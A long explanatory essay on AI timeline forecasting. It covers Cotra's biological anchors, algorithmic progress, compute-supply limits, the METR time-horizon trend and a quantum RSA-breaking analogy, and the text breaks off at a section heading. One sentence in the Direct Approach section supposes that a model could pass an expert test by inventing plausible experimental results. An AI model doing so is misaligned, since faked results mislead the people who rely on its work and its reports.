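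In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky disputed Cotra's assumption that the compute required halves every two to three years by applying that rate to the past. OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, is a transformer, a design published in 2017. At Cotra's rate, an older type of network built without later techniques should match GPT-2 with only about twice the compute. Similarly, a Go program using only the methods of 2006, when researchers were just learning how to train networks with more than a few layers, should play at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Yudkowsky thought neither result was believable.

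Nobody has run either test at full size, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran a small version of the first in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of network for text before 2017, in sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap kept widening as the models improved, as it does between quicksort and the simple method.

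Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute required by a factor of 352. Their figures imply that this advantage grows about 2.2x with each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-2 took roughly 10^21 FLOP, so an LSTM would have needed roughly 150 times as much compute to match it, whereas Cotra's halving time implies twice as much.

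The figure of 150 is an extrapolation, since GPT-2 had about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from transformers at only 7.2x, using a model that assumed the two designs improve with scale in the same way. But even the low end of their interval, 3.3x, is more than 2x, so Yudkowsky's objection holds on either estimate.

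There is less evidence on Go. Hernandez and Brown, whose paper was Cotra's main source for her halving time, guessed that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to match its play. DQN, DeepMind's 2013 method for learning video games, was seven years newer than the methods Yudkowsky had in mind. If the guess is even roughly right, 8 to 16 times is far too low.

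Effective compute works much better for comparing similar methods. Gundlach and colleagues undid several improvements made to transformers since 2017, and the older version improved with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one, so a single multiplier describes that kind of progress well. But the gains were small, under 2x for most changes, and they overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of all the changes tested, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a total of 21.7x on small models, but the changes together gave only 7.9x.

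This is a problem for anyone who puts a historical rate into the formula for T. Suppose a company trains larger and larger transformers of the same design. Compared with LSTMs, its methods seem to become 63% more efficient each year, because transformers gain more from scale, but they don't improve at all on the transformers it started with. R₀ is the requirement with today's methods, so the rate a has to measure progress beyond them. A rate measured against the methods of 2012 can be much too high.

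Ho and colleagues got the often-quoted total gain of 22,000x between 2014 and 2023 by extending their halving time over the whole period, and they warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x. Gundlach and colleagues can account for 3,360x at the compute levels of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from two changes, the transformer and DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should enlarge a model and its training data in equal proportion.

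### When an infeasible task becomes feasible

Cotra knew that a halving time couldn't describe every kind of progress. In a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she distinguishes steady improvement from breakthroughs that bring the difficulty of training a transformative model down from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Such a breakthrough can make the requirement finite for the first time, whereas steady improvement divides a requirement that is already finite by some factor.

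Software for planning problems, such as scheduling an airline's crews, shows how an average speed-up can hide much larger gains on some problems. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of programs from around 2001 and 2020 for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Better algorithms made the newer programs about 50 times faster on average, or only 1.2x a year, but such an average can only include problems that both the old and new programs finish. In one recent collection, 62% of the problems went from taking more than 24 hours to taking 104 seconds on average. That is an improvement of more than 800-fold, partly due to faster hardware, and its upper limit is unknown because the older programs might have needed a year or a century.

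Hernandez and Brown think their 44x figure misses progress for a similar reason. The measurement starts with AlexNet, the first system to reach that score, so it leaves out the gains from the ideas behind AlexNet. They argue that new capabilities might represent another 100x or more of algorithmic progress, and that the requirement for a capability often falls fastest before anyone achieves it. A forecast of an unreached milestone has to cover that period.

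Cotra gave reasons to expect slower progress. Researchers cannot directly optimise the computation needed to train transformative AI, because nobody has trained one, whereas large groups could directly optimise a score on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs in Hernandez and Brown's tests. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before the total computation required halved. She therefore adjusted upwards both the 16-month halving time from image recognition and the halving times of 13 to 36 months from older research on other problems.

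Both arguments are reasonable, but they can't be combined to give a corrected halving time. Hernandez and Brown's argument concerns capabilities that have been achieved, so someone had found the ideas they needed. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, also cited by Ho and colleagues, found that many had barely improved while others had improved enormously. Even a correct average rate wouldn't show when the requirement will fall for a milestone that still lacks an essential idea.

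### How the 2020 forecast fared

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks Cotra's inputs against later events, using a comparison by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. It also covers Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which allowed AI to speed up AI research. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x a year.

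| Growth per year | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The expected figure for physical compute is 3.6 divided by 1.3, or about 2.8. About three-quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from methods. Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices quite well. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

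Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant 3.6x a year, that takes

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years,

and at 10.7x it takes 11.7 years. Counting from 2020, the first rate arrives in about 2042 and the second in about 2032. Cotra's own median was later, at 2052, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.

Alexander blames her reliance on AlexNet. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by the standards of later research, and he thinks methods improve faster on hard targets. She also adjusted the rate downwards, which accounts for more than a third of the ten-year gap. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's 1.7x unadjusted, effective compute would have grown about 4.7x a year and taken 18 years to increase by the required amount.

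The observed 3.0x is uncertain, for the reason Gundlach and colleagues give. Cotra defined her requirement by the methods of 2020, when developers already used transformers, so only later gains count. The main ones Gundlach and colleagues list are 3.7x from balancing model size and data, and 2x from mixture-of-experts designs. Together they come to about 7x by 2023, or just under 2x a year. Better data and later stages of training would add to this. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that teaching models to reason at length before answering was worth as much as ten times more pre-training compute, though the model then uses more compute each time someone runs it. Cotra's 1.3x was almost certainly too low, but nobody knows by how much.

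Alexander also writes that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it predicted artificial general intelligence in 2030, "which matches the current vibes". The new growth rates alone moved the model's date for automating the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox cutting the requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 effective FLOP. The new requirement is also a guess, based on a rough judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

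The retrospective does support Cotra on one point. Yudkowsky had expected researchers to abandon her assumed route for something that a rate of algorithmic progress couldn't describe. Alexander sees no such break up to 2026. He notes a sudden improvement in 2024, when developers began to let models compute for longer before answering, but considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. Gundlach and colleagues' results would lead us to expect this, because the leading models of 2020 and 2026 are both transformers, and effective compute works best for comparing similar methods. The lack of a break so far is weak evidence about a milestone that might need a different kind of method.

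### Breaking RSA-2048

Researchers know a method for breaking RSA encryption with a quantum computer, and they can calculate the resources it needs. RSA protects much of the world's online traffic. Anyone who could find the two prime factors of a very large number could break it, and in the common version, RSA-2048, that number has 617 digits. Ordinary computers can't do this in any practical time with known methods. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer do it quickly. Researchers have been reducing the resources it needs ever since.

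The requirement is measured in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Physical qubits are error-prone, so a useful machine has to combine many of them to make each reliable qubit.

| Year | Who made the estimate | Physical qubits to break RSA-2048 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Craig Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week |
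| 2026 | Iceberg Quantum, an Australian company | Under 100,000 | About a month |

An estimate from 2012 had put the number of qubits at about a billion. Gidney, who works at Google, made the same assumptions about hardware in 2025 as he and Ekerå had in 2019. In both estimates, the qubits sit in a flat grid and interact only with their neighbours, each operation fails one time in a thousand, and the machine checks for errors every microsecond. The twentyfold fall between 2019 and 2025 therefore came entirely from better methods, including a more compact way to do the arithmetic and denser storage for idle qubits.

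Some of that reduction in qubits came from running the machine for longer. Twenty million qubits for 8 hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a full week is 168 million, so the 2025 method may use as much total qubit-time as the older one. A forecaster who counted qubits would have moved the predicted date years earlier, but would have seen hardly any progress by counting qubit-hours instead.

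If the number of good enough qubits doubled every year from 105, the size of Google's Willow chip of December 2024, supply would reach 100,000 in late 2034, a million in early 2038 and 20 million in mid-2042. These dates differ only because the number of qubits required differs. AI forecasters are in a weaker position because they have no equivalent of Shor's algorithm from which to calculate a requirement.

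Each estimate was for a method known at the time, and that number of qubits would be enough only if the hardware behaved as assumed. If errors struck many neighbouring qubits at once, for example, even 20 million might not be enough. The 2026 estimate relies on error-correcting codes that need connections between distant qubits, so it doesn't apply to a flat grid that connects only neighbours. None of the estimates was a minimum, because mathematicians haven't proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. If someone finds a fast enough method for them, breaking RSA-2048 will require no qubits.

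## From uncertain requirements to probabilities by year

Even without an equivalent of Shor's algorithm, AI forecasters can assign a probability to each possible resource requirement. As supply grows, it meets more of these possible requirements each year. The chance that the milestone comes within reach in a given year is the total probability of the requirements first met that year.

A forecast also has to include some probability that no amount of compute is enough with present ideas, because growth in the supply of compute doesn't help in that case.

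### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster assigns an 80% probability, spread evenly, to the milestone needing between one and 10^12 times the compute of today's largest training run, and 20% to no amount being enough. Each of the twelve orders of magnitude then gets 80/12 = 6.7 percentage points. Effective compute has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year. If that continues and some project uses the new compute immediately, the milestone has a 6.7% chance of arriving in the first year, and the cumulative probability reaches 50% after seven and a half years.

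Now suppose five years go by without success. Those years rule out 33.3 points and leave 66.7, of which 46.7 are on the seven orders still to come and 20 on "no amount". Dividing by what is left gives

chance for the next year = 6.7 / 66.7 = 10%

probability of "no amount" = 20 / 66.7 = 30%.

The forecaster is now less confident that some amount of compute would be enough, but more confident that the milestone will arrive next year, because if some amount is enough, there are fewer amounts left that it could be.

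In general, if a share w lies evenly over N orders, supply covers g orders a year, and x orders have already failed, the yearly chance is

(w × g / N) / (1 − w × x / N).

If growth in effective compute slows to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after the fifth year, about one doubling annually, the yearly chance of reaching the milestone drops from 10% to 3%. The date when the total chance reaches 50% moves from 7.5 to 13.3 years after the start.

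Even if the answer is "no amount", the milestone could still arrive, because somebody may find the missing idea. If there is a 3% chance of that each year, and the idea works immediately, the chance that the milestone arrives in the sixth year rises from 10% to 11%. After a slowdown, it rises from 3% to about 4%.

### What depends on the even spread

The next table keeps the 80% probability and the range of twelve orders of magnitude, but puts three-quarters of that probability in either the lower or the upper half of the range. The last three columns describe the sixth year, after five years of failure.

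| Where the 80% lies | Chance in year 1 | Chance in year 6 | "No amount" by then | Chance in year 6 if growth falls to 0.3 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the lower six orders | 10% | 20% | 40% | 6% |
| Evenly over all twelve | 6.7% | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Mostly in the upper six orders | 3.3% | 4% | 24% | 1.2% |

In every row, failure makes "no amount" more likely, and slower growth cuts the yearly chance by 70%. The yearly chance differs by a factor of five between the top and bottom rows, and a forecaster can choose a row only on the basis of a belief about the requirement.

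Spreading the 80% evenly over orders of magnitude also makes a claim about the unknown method, because it assumes that the requirement is as likely to lie between 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP as between 10^34 and 10^35. Spreading it evenly over FLOP instead would put nine-tenths of it in the highest order of magnitude and give the milestone almost no chance of arriving for eleven years.

### Cotra's weights

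Cotra used a separate range of requirements for each of her six anchors and gave each anchor a weight.

| Hypothesis | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% |
| Short horizon | 20% |
| Medium horizon | 30% |
| Long horizon | 15% |
| Genome | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% |
| None of these is enough | 10% |

The probability that a project can afford transformative AI by year t is then

P(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + w₆F₆(t)

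where w is an anchor's weight and F(t) is the share of that anchor's range that supply has covered by year t. Cotra had the price of compute halve every 2.5 years and spending grow towards a fixed share of the economy. She also let better methods lower each range, but only so far. The medium-horizon median could fall by three orders of magnitude from its 2020 level, the long-horizon median by four and the evolution median by five, to 10^36 FLOP.

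Her median date was 2052. Karnofsky's summary gives slightly later figures, with a chance above 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. The last row of the table limits the total probability to 90%.

Uncertainty about the method affects the forecast through that last 10%, the weights, and the limits on how far methods can improve. It may also affect the starting requirement. Cotra estimated that machines were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. In *Open Thread 422*, Scott Alexander relays a point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that the comparisons behind this estimate had mostly nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020. If so, her starting requirement wasn't really a requirement for 2020's methods, and it is unclear how much of the progress since 2020 a forecaster should subtract from it.

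Cotra's result also looks more certain than it should. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she used single values instead of ranges for important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

Other models also use her requirement. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson's 2023 extension of her model starts from her median of 10^35 FLOP for AI that can do every job. It places the requirement for AI that can do a fifth of all jobs somewhere between that figure and the compute used for existing systems. An error in her median therefore shifts his dates too.

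### Twelve extra orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo spent months changing the settings in Cotra's spreadsheet and found that the most important disagreement was over how much of the probability lies below 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) turns this into a thought experiment about how likely it is that somebody would build transformative AI by the end of 2020 if they had far more compute. In the experiment, every computer becomes a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory to match, so a project that really used 10^23 FLOP, such as GPT-3, could use 10^35.

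He sketches five projects that researchers might try:

- train a brain-sized network on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store and on the text of the internet
- train a much larger language model, link many copies into organisations that divide up tasks, and breed the organisations that do best
- rerun evolution with shortcuts, such as free food for animals that solve puzzles
- let software design and test machines in very detailed simulations
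- simulate a roughly scanned human brain and keep varying it until it learns.

The last project uses the whole budget. Simulating one brain for a year takes about 10^25 FLOP, and he allows 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo puts the chance that this leads to something transformative at 90%, or 99% if he ignores the possibility that he is missing something. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%.

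He also calculates how the disagreement changes the date. Someone who answers 80% has to move 30 percentage points from above 10^35 to below it. If they distribute those points in proportion to the existing probabilities, every probability below 10^35 grows by a factor of 80/50 = 1.6. The year to which Cotra gave 30%, a little after 2040, then gets 48%, so the median comes about ten years earlier.

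Some readers disputed the proportional step. A reason to think that 10^35 FLOP is enough may not be a reason to think that 10^28 is. In that case, the extra probability belongs near 10^35, and the probabilities for early years don't change. Kokotajlo answered that his arguments work almost as well for 10^34, and then for 10^33, so the distribution shouldn't drop abruptly at 10^35. He is right about that, but the distribution could decline gradually over the top few orders of magnitude without making 10^28 any more likely.

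Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tested the brain-simulation project on the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 worm brains for a day each, over 100 generations, takes

302 × 1.2×10^6 × 86,400 × 100 × 100 ≈ 3×10^17 FLOP,

which cost about $3 at the time. Yet as far as Shah knew, nobody had managed to simulate a worm. Kokotajlo suggested that worms may be harder to imitate per neuron than people, because a worm's genes can specify each of its few neurons individually. Shah replied that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the search would cost only $300. On his account, researchers had far more than enough compute for a worm and still lacked the method.

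Carlsmith answered the question route by route, for a slightly different milestone: AI that plans strategically and outperforms the best people at tasks that confer power. He gave scaled-up language models a 35% chance of reaching it with 10^35 FLOP or less. If they failed, he gave the game-playing network a 40% chance, which adds 26 points, and if that failed too, he gave everything else a 10% chance, which adds 4, for a total of 65%. He gave a 25% chance that 10^29 FLOP or less would be enough, then subtracted 5 points for the time needed to collect data, hire people and learn from experiments, which left about 20% by 2030. He stressed that he was making up the numbers as he went.

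Available compute has since reached roughly the lower of his two marks, 10^29 FLOP. If methods have become two to three times more efficient each year since 2020, Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP was equivalent by late 2026 to between 3×10^28 and 4×10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. If we apply Carlsmith's numbers to transformative AI, which hasn't arrived, we can rule out the 25% he placed below 10^29. Of the remaining 75 percentage points, 40 lie between 10^29 and 10^35, so the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough falls from 65% to 53%. If those 40 points are spread evenly across the six orders of magnitude, there is a 9% chance that the next one is enough.

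### Shulman's flat prior

Carl Shulman defended the even spread on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He argued that AI was never likely to need as little compute as a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute, which is about what the earliest researchers had. He also thought it unlikely to need as much as evolution used, because engineers can avoid much of evolution's waste, such as repeating the same fatal mutations. Between those ends, he saw no strong reason to prefer one order of magnitude to another. In 2005, he would have given similar weight to 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 operations, then lowered the chance of AI arriving in the next five or ten years because nothing looked close to working.

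He then asked how fast the field was moving through the range. The compute behind AI systems has grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952, perhaps 24. A little more than half of that growth happened in the 58 years to 2010, and the rest has come about four times as fast. A flat prior over the range therefore makes AI about four times as likely to arrive in a recent year as in an earlier one. Shulman estimated that the current scale-up would cover about half of the remaining range in roughly ten years, so he put about half of his probability in those years, assuming people can build such AI at all.

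The numbers roughly agree with Epoch AI's. The evolution estimate of 10^41 FLOP is 14 orders of magnitude above 5×10^26 FLOP, and growth of 5x a year covers 7 of them in ten years. But at Epoch's rate of cost growth, the largest run would by then cost about $135 trillion, so better methods would have to cover much of the distance.

The flat prior does not account for when the method will be found. It assumes the milestone arrives when supply reaches the requirement, so it relies on Shulman's view that ideas follow soon after compute.

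On another episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu interpreted the same growth differently. They counted nine or ten orders of magnitude of compute growth over ten years, then asked how many core abilities AI had gained in that time and how many it still needs before it can transform the economy. This approach avoids guessing the total compute required, but the forecaster needs a list of the missing abilities, and some of those may not come from compute.

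### Growth in compute as trials

Davidson tried to forecast AI without estimating a requirement at all. His *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, treats the search for AI as a series of trials, each of which might succeed. If the first trial had a probability p and n trials have failed, the next one succeeds with probability

1 / (1/p + n).

This generalises a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened before.

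A trial can be a calendar year. Davidson started counting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and his central value for p was 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the sixteen years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4%. A trial can also be a 1% increase in the compute of the largest AI system. A tenfold increase is then 231 trials, and years of rapid growth contain many more trials than years of slow growth.

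Under this rule, each failure lowers the chance of success on the next trial, whereas under an even spread it raises that chance. If one trial is a whole order of magnitude and p is 1/15, the first order has the same 6.7% chance as in the worked example. After five failures, the next order has a 5% chance (1/20), compared with 10% under the even spread. The total over all twelve orders is 46% instead of 80%. The even spread has an upper end, so each failure concentrates the probability on the range that remains below it, while Davidson's rule has no upper end and treats each failure as a sign that success is harder than it seemed.

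Combining several definitions of a trial, Davidson estimated a probability of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which puts the median well beyond this century. Uncertainty about the unknown method enters through p. He chose the yearly value of p by looking at how often other ambitious research projects had succeeded. For compute trials he drew partly on the lifetime and evolution estimates, which brings back the uncertainty he wanted to avoid. He also deliberately ignored how capable AI systems already looked, so a forecaster should treat his figures as a starting point and adjust them for that evidence.

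### A requirement from scaling laws

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu tried to calculate a sufficient amount without using biology. Their *Direct Approach*, published by Epoch AI, starts with a language model's loss. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly which word a person will write next. DeepMind's scaling law of 2022 adds this part, E, to the terms for parameters and training text that Ho and colleagues used:

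L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where D counts the training text in tokens, or word fragments. The excess, L − E, is also the average amount of evidence per token with which an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. A judge who wants to be 90% sure needs evidence of ln 9, or 2.2, so the model can pass for human over roughly

k = 2.2 / (L − E) tokens.

Human readers are worse than an ideal judge, so k must be multiplied by some factor for them. Barnett and Besiroglu reason that if experts couldn't tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model could replace the people who write them. Enough compute to make k as long as a paper would then be sufficient, though a better method might need less.

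With DeepMind's constants, a well-balanced run of 5×10^26 FLOP has an excess of 0.085, and an ideal judge needs about 26 tokens. Suppose an expert needs 50 times as many, or 1,300. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that length by only 1.42, so a short paper of 10,000 tokens would take about 3×10^32 FLOP. If the expert needs only 10 times as many tokens as the ideal judge, the estimate rises to 10^37 FLOP. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted DeepMind's data in 2024, and their constants lower the first estimate to about 2×10^30 FLOP.

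Epoch AI combined such estimates with projections of supply in an interactive model, whose default settings gave a median in the early 2030s. Of the procedures compared here, this one depends least on an unknown method, because it assumes a specific one, training a language model to predict text. But a model that can write like a scientist may not be able to do science. An expert who reads a paper usually can't tell whether the experiment took place, so a model might pass the test by inventing a plausible result.

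### From FLOP to task length

By 2026 some of the best-known forecasters had stopped deriving a requirement from brains. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, expresses the requirement as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes half the time. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports the team's guess that AI will start to speed up its own development seriously once the horizon is between a few weeks and a few months. The same ability might correspond to a very different horizon on METR's tests, which most forecasters use for their horizon figures.

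A simple extrapolation has the same form as the calculation for compute:

T = d × log₂(H / H₀)

where H₀ is the horizon now, H the horizon required, and d the time in which it doubles. In May 2026 METR, which evaluates leading models, listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks can measure reliably. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. With a doubling time of four months, three working weeks (120 hours) are about 12 months away and three working months (500 hours) about 20. If the true requirement is a hundred times longer, it takes another 27 months.

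A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review of the project's earlier scenario, asked how much the project's estimates change with each new data point. In this simple version they change a good deal, since a doubling time of seven months, which METR found for 2019 to 2025, would turn the 20 months into 35.

The project's own model, released in December 2025, is much more elaborate but still includes compute. Horizons lengthen as effective compute grows, and the speed of research depends on compute for experiments as well as on human and AI labour. Slower growth in compute would delay the model's milestones. But its estimate of the effective compute they require comes from extending the trend in task length, rather than from a brain or from evolution.

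This is an improvement, because testers can measure a new model's horizon within weeks, whereas a forecaster who estimates a requirement of 10^35 FLOP might wait decades for evidence. But nobody knows yet what task length is enough to automate AI research, or whether success at self-contained software tasks carries over to research that has no clear test of success.

### Whether the prior does all the work

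*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that no probability distribution can make an estimate reliable when nobody understands the quantity being estimated. Its example is guessing the number of car dealerships in the United States by combining five rough figures, such as how often people buy a car. If each figure is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. But if one of the five could be off by any amount, so could the answer. According to the essay, the compute required for AI is a figure that could be off by any amount.

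Alexander had defended Cotra by arguing that her highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the dates. The essay answers with a hypothetical economist who predicts growth of 2.5%, with a 10% chance that the Second Coming ends all work and a 10% chance that aliens hand over their technology. Those extremes also cancel out, but a prime minister who read the forecast would start to doubt the 2.5%.

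The comparison is harsh, since animals did evolve intelligence, but the criticism of Alexander's defence is sound. The median is stable when the weights change because the extremes cancel out, but that stability doesn't show that the anchor in the middle is right.

Where the range begins makes a similar difference. Suppose a forecaster spreads 80% evenly over the orders of magnitude up to 10^41 FLOP and gives the other 20% to "no amount". If the range starts at today's largest run, it covers 14 orders, and the next order has a 5.7% chance. If the forecaster had started in 1952 with the same rule, the range would have covered about 38 orders, and compute would have passed 24 of them without the milestone arriving. The next order would now have a 4.3% chance, and "no amount" would have risen to 40%. Shulman could reply that nobody should have expected much from the compute of the 1950s, so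 those failures are weak evidence, but he would again need a view about the requirement to say how weak.

So the objection is correct about the level of the probabilities, but it is much less damaging to comparisons made with the same prior. Suppose one forecaster gives the next order of magnitude 4% and another gives it 20%. If growth falls from one order of magnitude a year to 0.3, both have to cut the part of their yearly chance that comes from compute by 70%. Both also have to raise the probability they give to "no amount" when supply passes a requirement they took seriously and the milestone doesn't arrive.

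Forecasters need evidence about how close existing systems are to the milestone to set the level of the probability, and most of them use it. Shulman lowered his near-term probability for 2005 because no system looked close, and in 2023 he cited the rapid progress of language models to support a high one.

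## When the supply of computing power, data or energy slows

The dates in the earlier examples assume that supply keeps growing at a steady rate. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether electricity, chips, data or the speed of signals would prevent that growth. The largest training runs then used about 5×10^25 FLOP, and six more years of growth at 4x a year would take them to 2×10^29. Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible by 2030 for a developer willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

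### How Epoch AI calculated the limits

The estimate for electricity starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, arithmetic on shorter numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed would therefore rise by a factor of

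5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200,

to about 6 gigawatts.

US data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity, which would reach 90 by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other uses would take 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share, or about 8 gigawatts, into one training run. No single campus was likely to have that much, so the developer would have to link several.

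The run would also need about 20 million H100s or their equivalent. The steps holding back AI chip production were packaging the parts together and making the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expected the number of chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year and new chips to get 44% faster each year. In its median projection, a leading developer could put 100 million H100 equivalents into training by 2030.

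For data, it used DeepMind's finding that a well-balanced model learns from about 20 tokens per parameter. With training compute at 6 × parameters × tokens, as before, a run on D tokens uses

6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP.

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of 7.5×10^28 FLOP but not one of 2×10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, which would be enough for the larger run.

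The remaining limit is time. Developers process text in batches, which have to go through the network one after another. Within a batch, the network's layers also have to run in order, and each takes at least 120 microseconds. Epoch AI calculated that the largest model anyone could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters. At 60 million tokens per batch, it would need about 230 million batches, leaving a tenth of a second for each. Training it would use 6×10^31 FLOP, 300 times as much as the run Epoch AI was considering.

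| Limit | What a leading developer might have by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several campuses | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Signal delays | Runs of up to nine months | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

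Power was the limit most likely to bind first, followed by chips.

### Developments since 2024

Chip production has kept to the projected path. Epoch AI's assumptions about the number and speed of chips imply that new computing power would grow between 1.9x and 2.9x a year. It has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. According to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. In 2024, analysts had expected Nvidia to ship at most 2 million H100s that year.

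Memory is still scarce. SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire output for 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

Electricity hasn't stopped the growth either. At the start of 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needed by the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's power consumption at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. New Carlisle, an Amazon campus that Anthropic uses, is one of several sites that have held the record for computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing capacity of 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI also found that the record has doubled every seven months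 since August 2024. At that pace, it would rise from 700,000 to 20 million H100 equivalents in under three years.

The grid could still slow that pace. In 2024 new US power plants were waiting about five years for a connection, and new transmission lines took about ten. Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

The 2024 estimate was more optimistic about how much power one training run could get. It assumed that a run could use 80% of a company's AI capacity, but Epoch AI later found that AI power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If a company with 10 gigawatts put only a third into one run, the run would get 3.3 gigawatts instead of 8. The company could move capacity from other uses for a few months, but this would become more expensive because customers' demand for AI output is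 growing faster than the capacity to serve them.

Money may now be the tightest constraint. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies could keep increasing it only by borrowing, drawing on savings or raising money from investors. The AI laboratories show no sign of restraint so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, and its spending is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI.

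OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their use can grow faster than the total for a while. But if their use grew 4x a year and the total grew 2.6x, they would go from using a quarter of the world's AI compute to using all of it in about three years.

The largest known training run is still Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP from 2025, which was ahead of the 2024 trend when xAI announced it. To reach 2×10^29 by the end of 2030, the record would have to grow about 4.5x a year from now on. Part of the past growth came from making training runs 1.4x longer each year, which can't continue that long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* argues that runs much longer than a year are unlikely, since better chips and methods would make the model outdated before it was finished. Without that 1.4x, growth of 4.8x a year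 would fall to 3.4x unless developers expanded their clusters faster.

None of this rules out the 2030 run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reached the same conclusion in September 2025. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips and energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### What happened to the data limit

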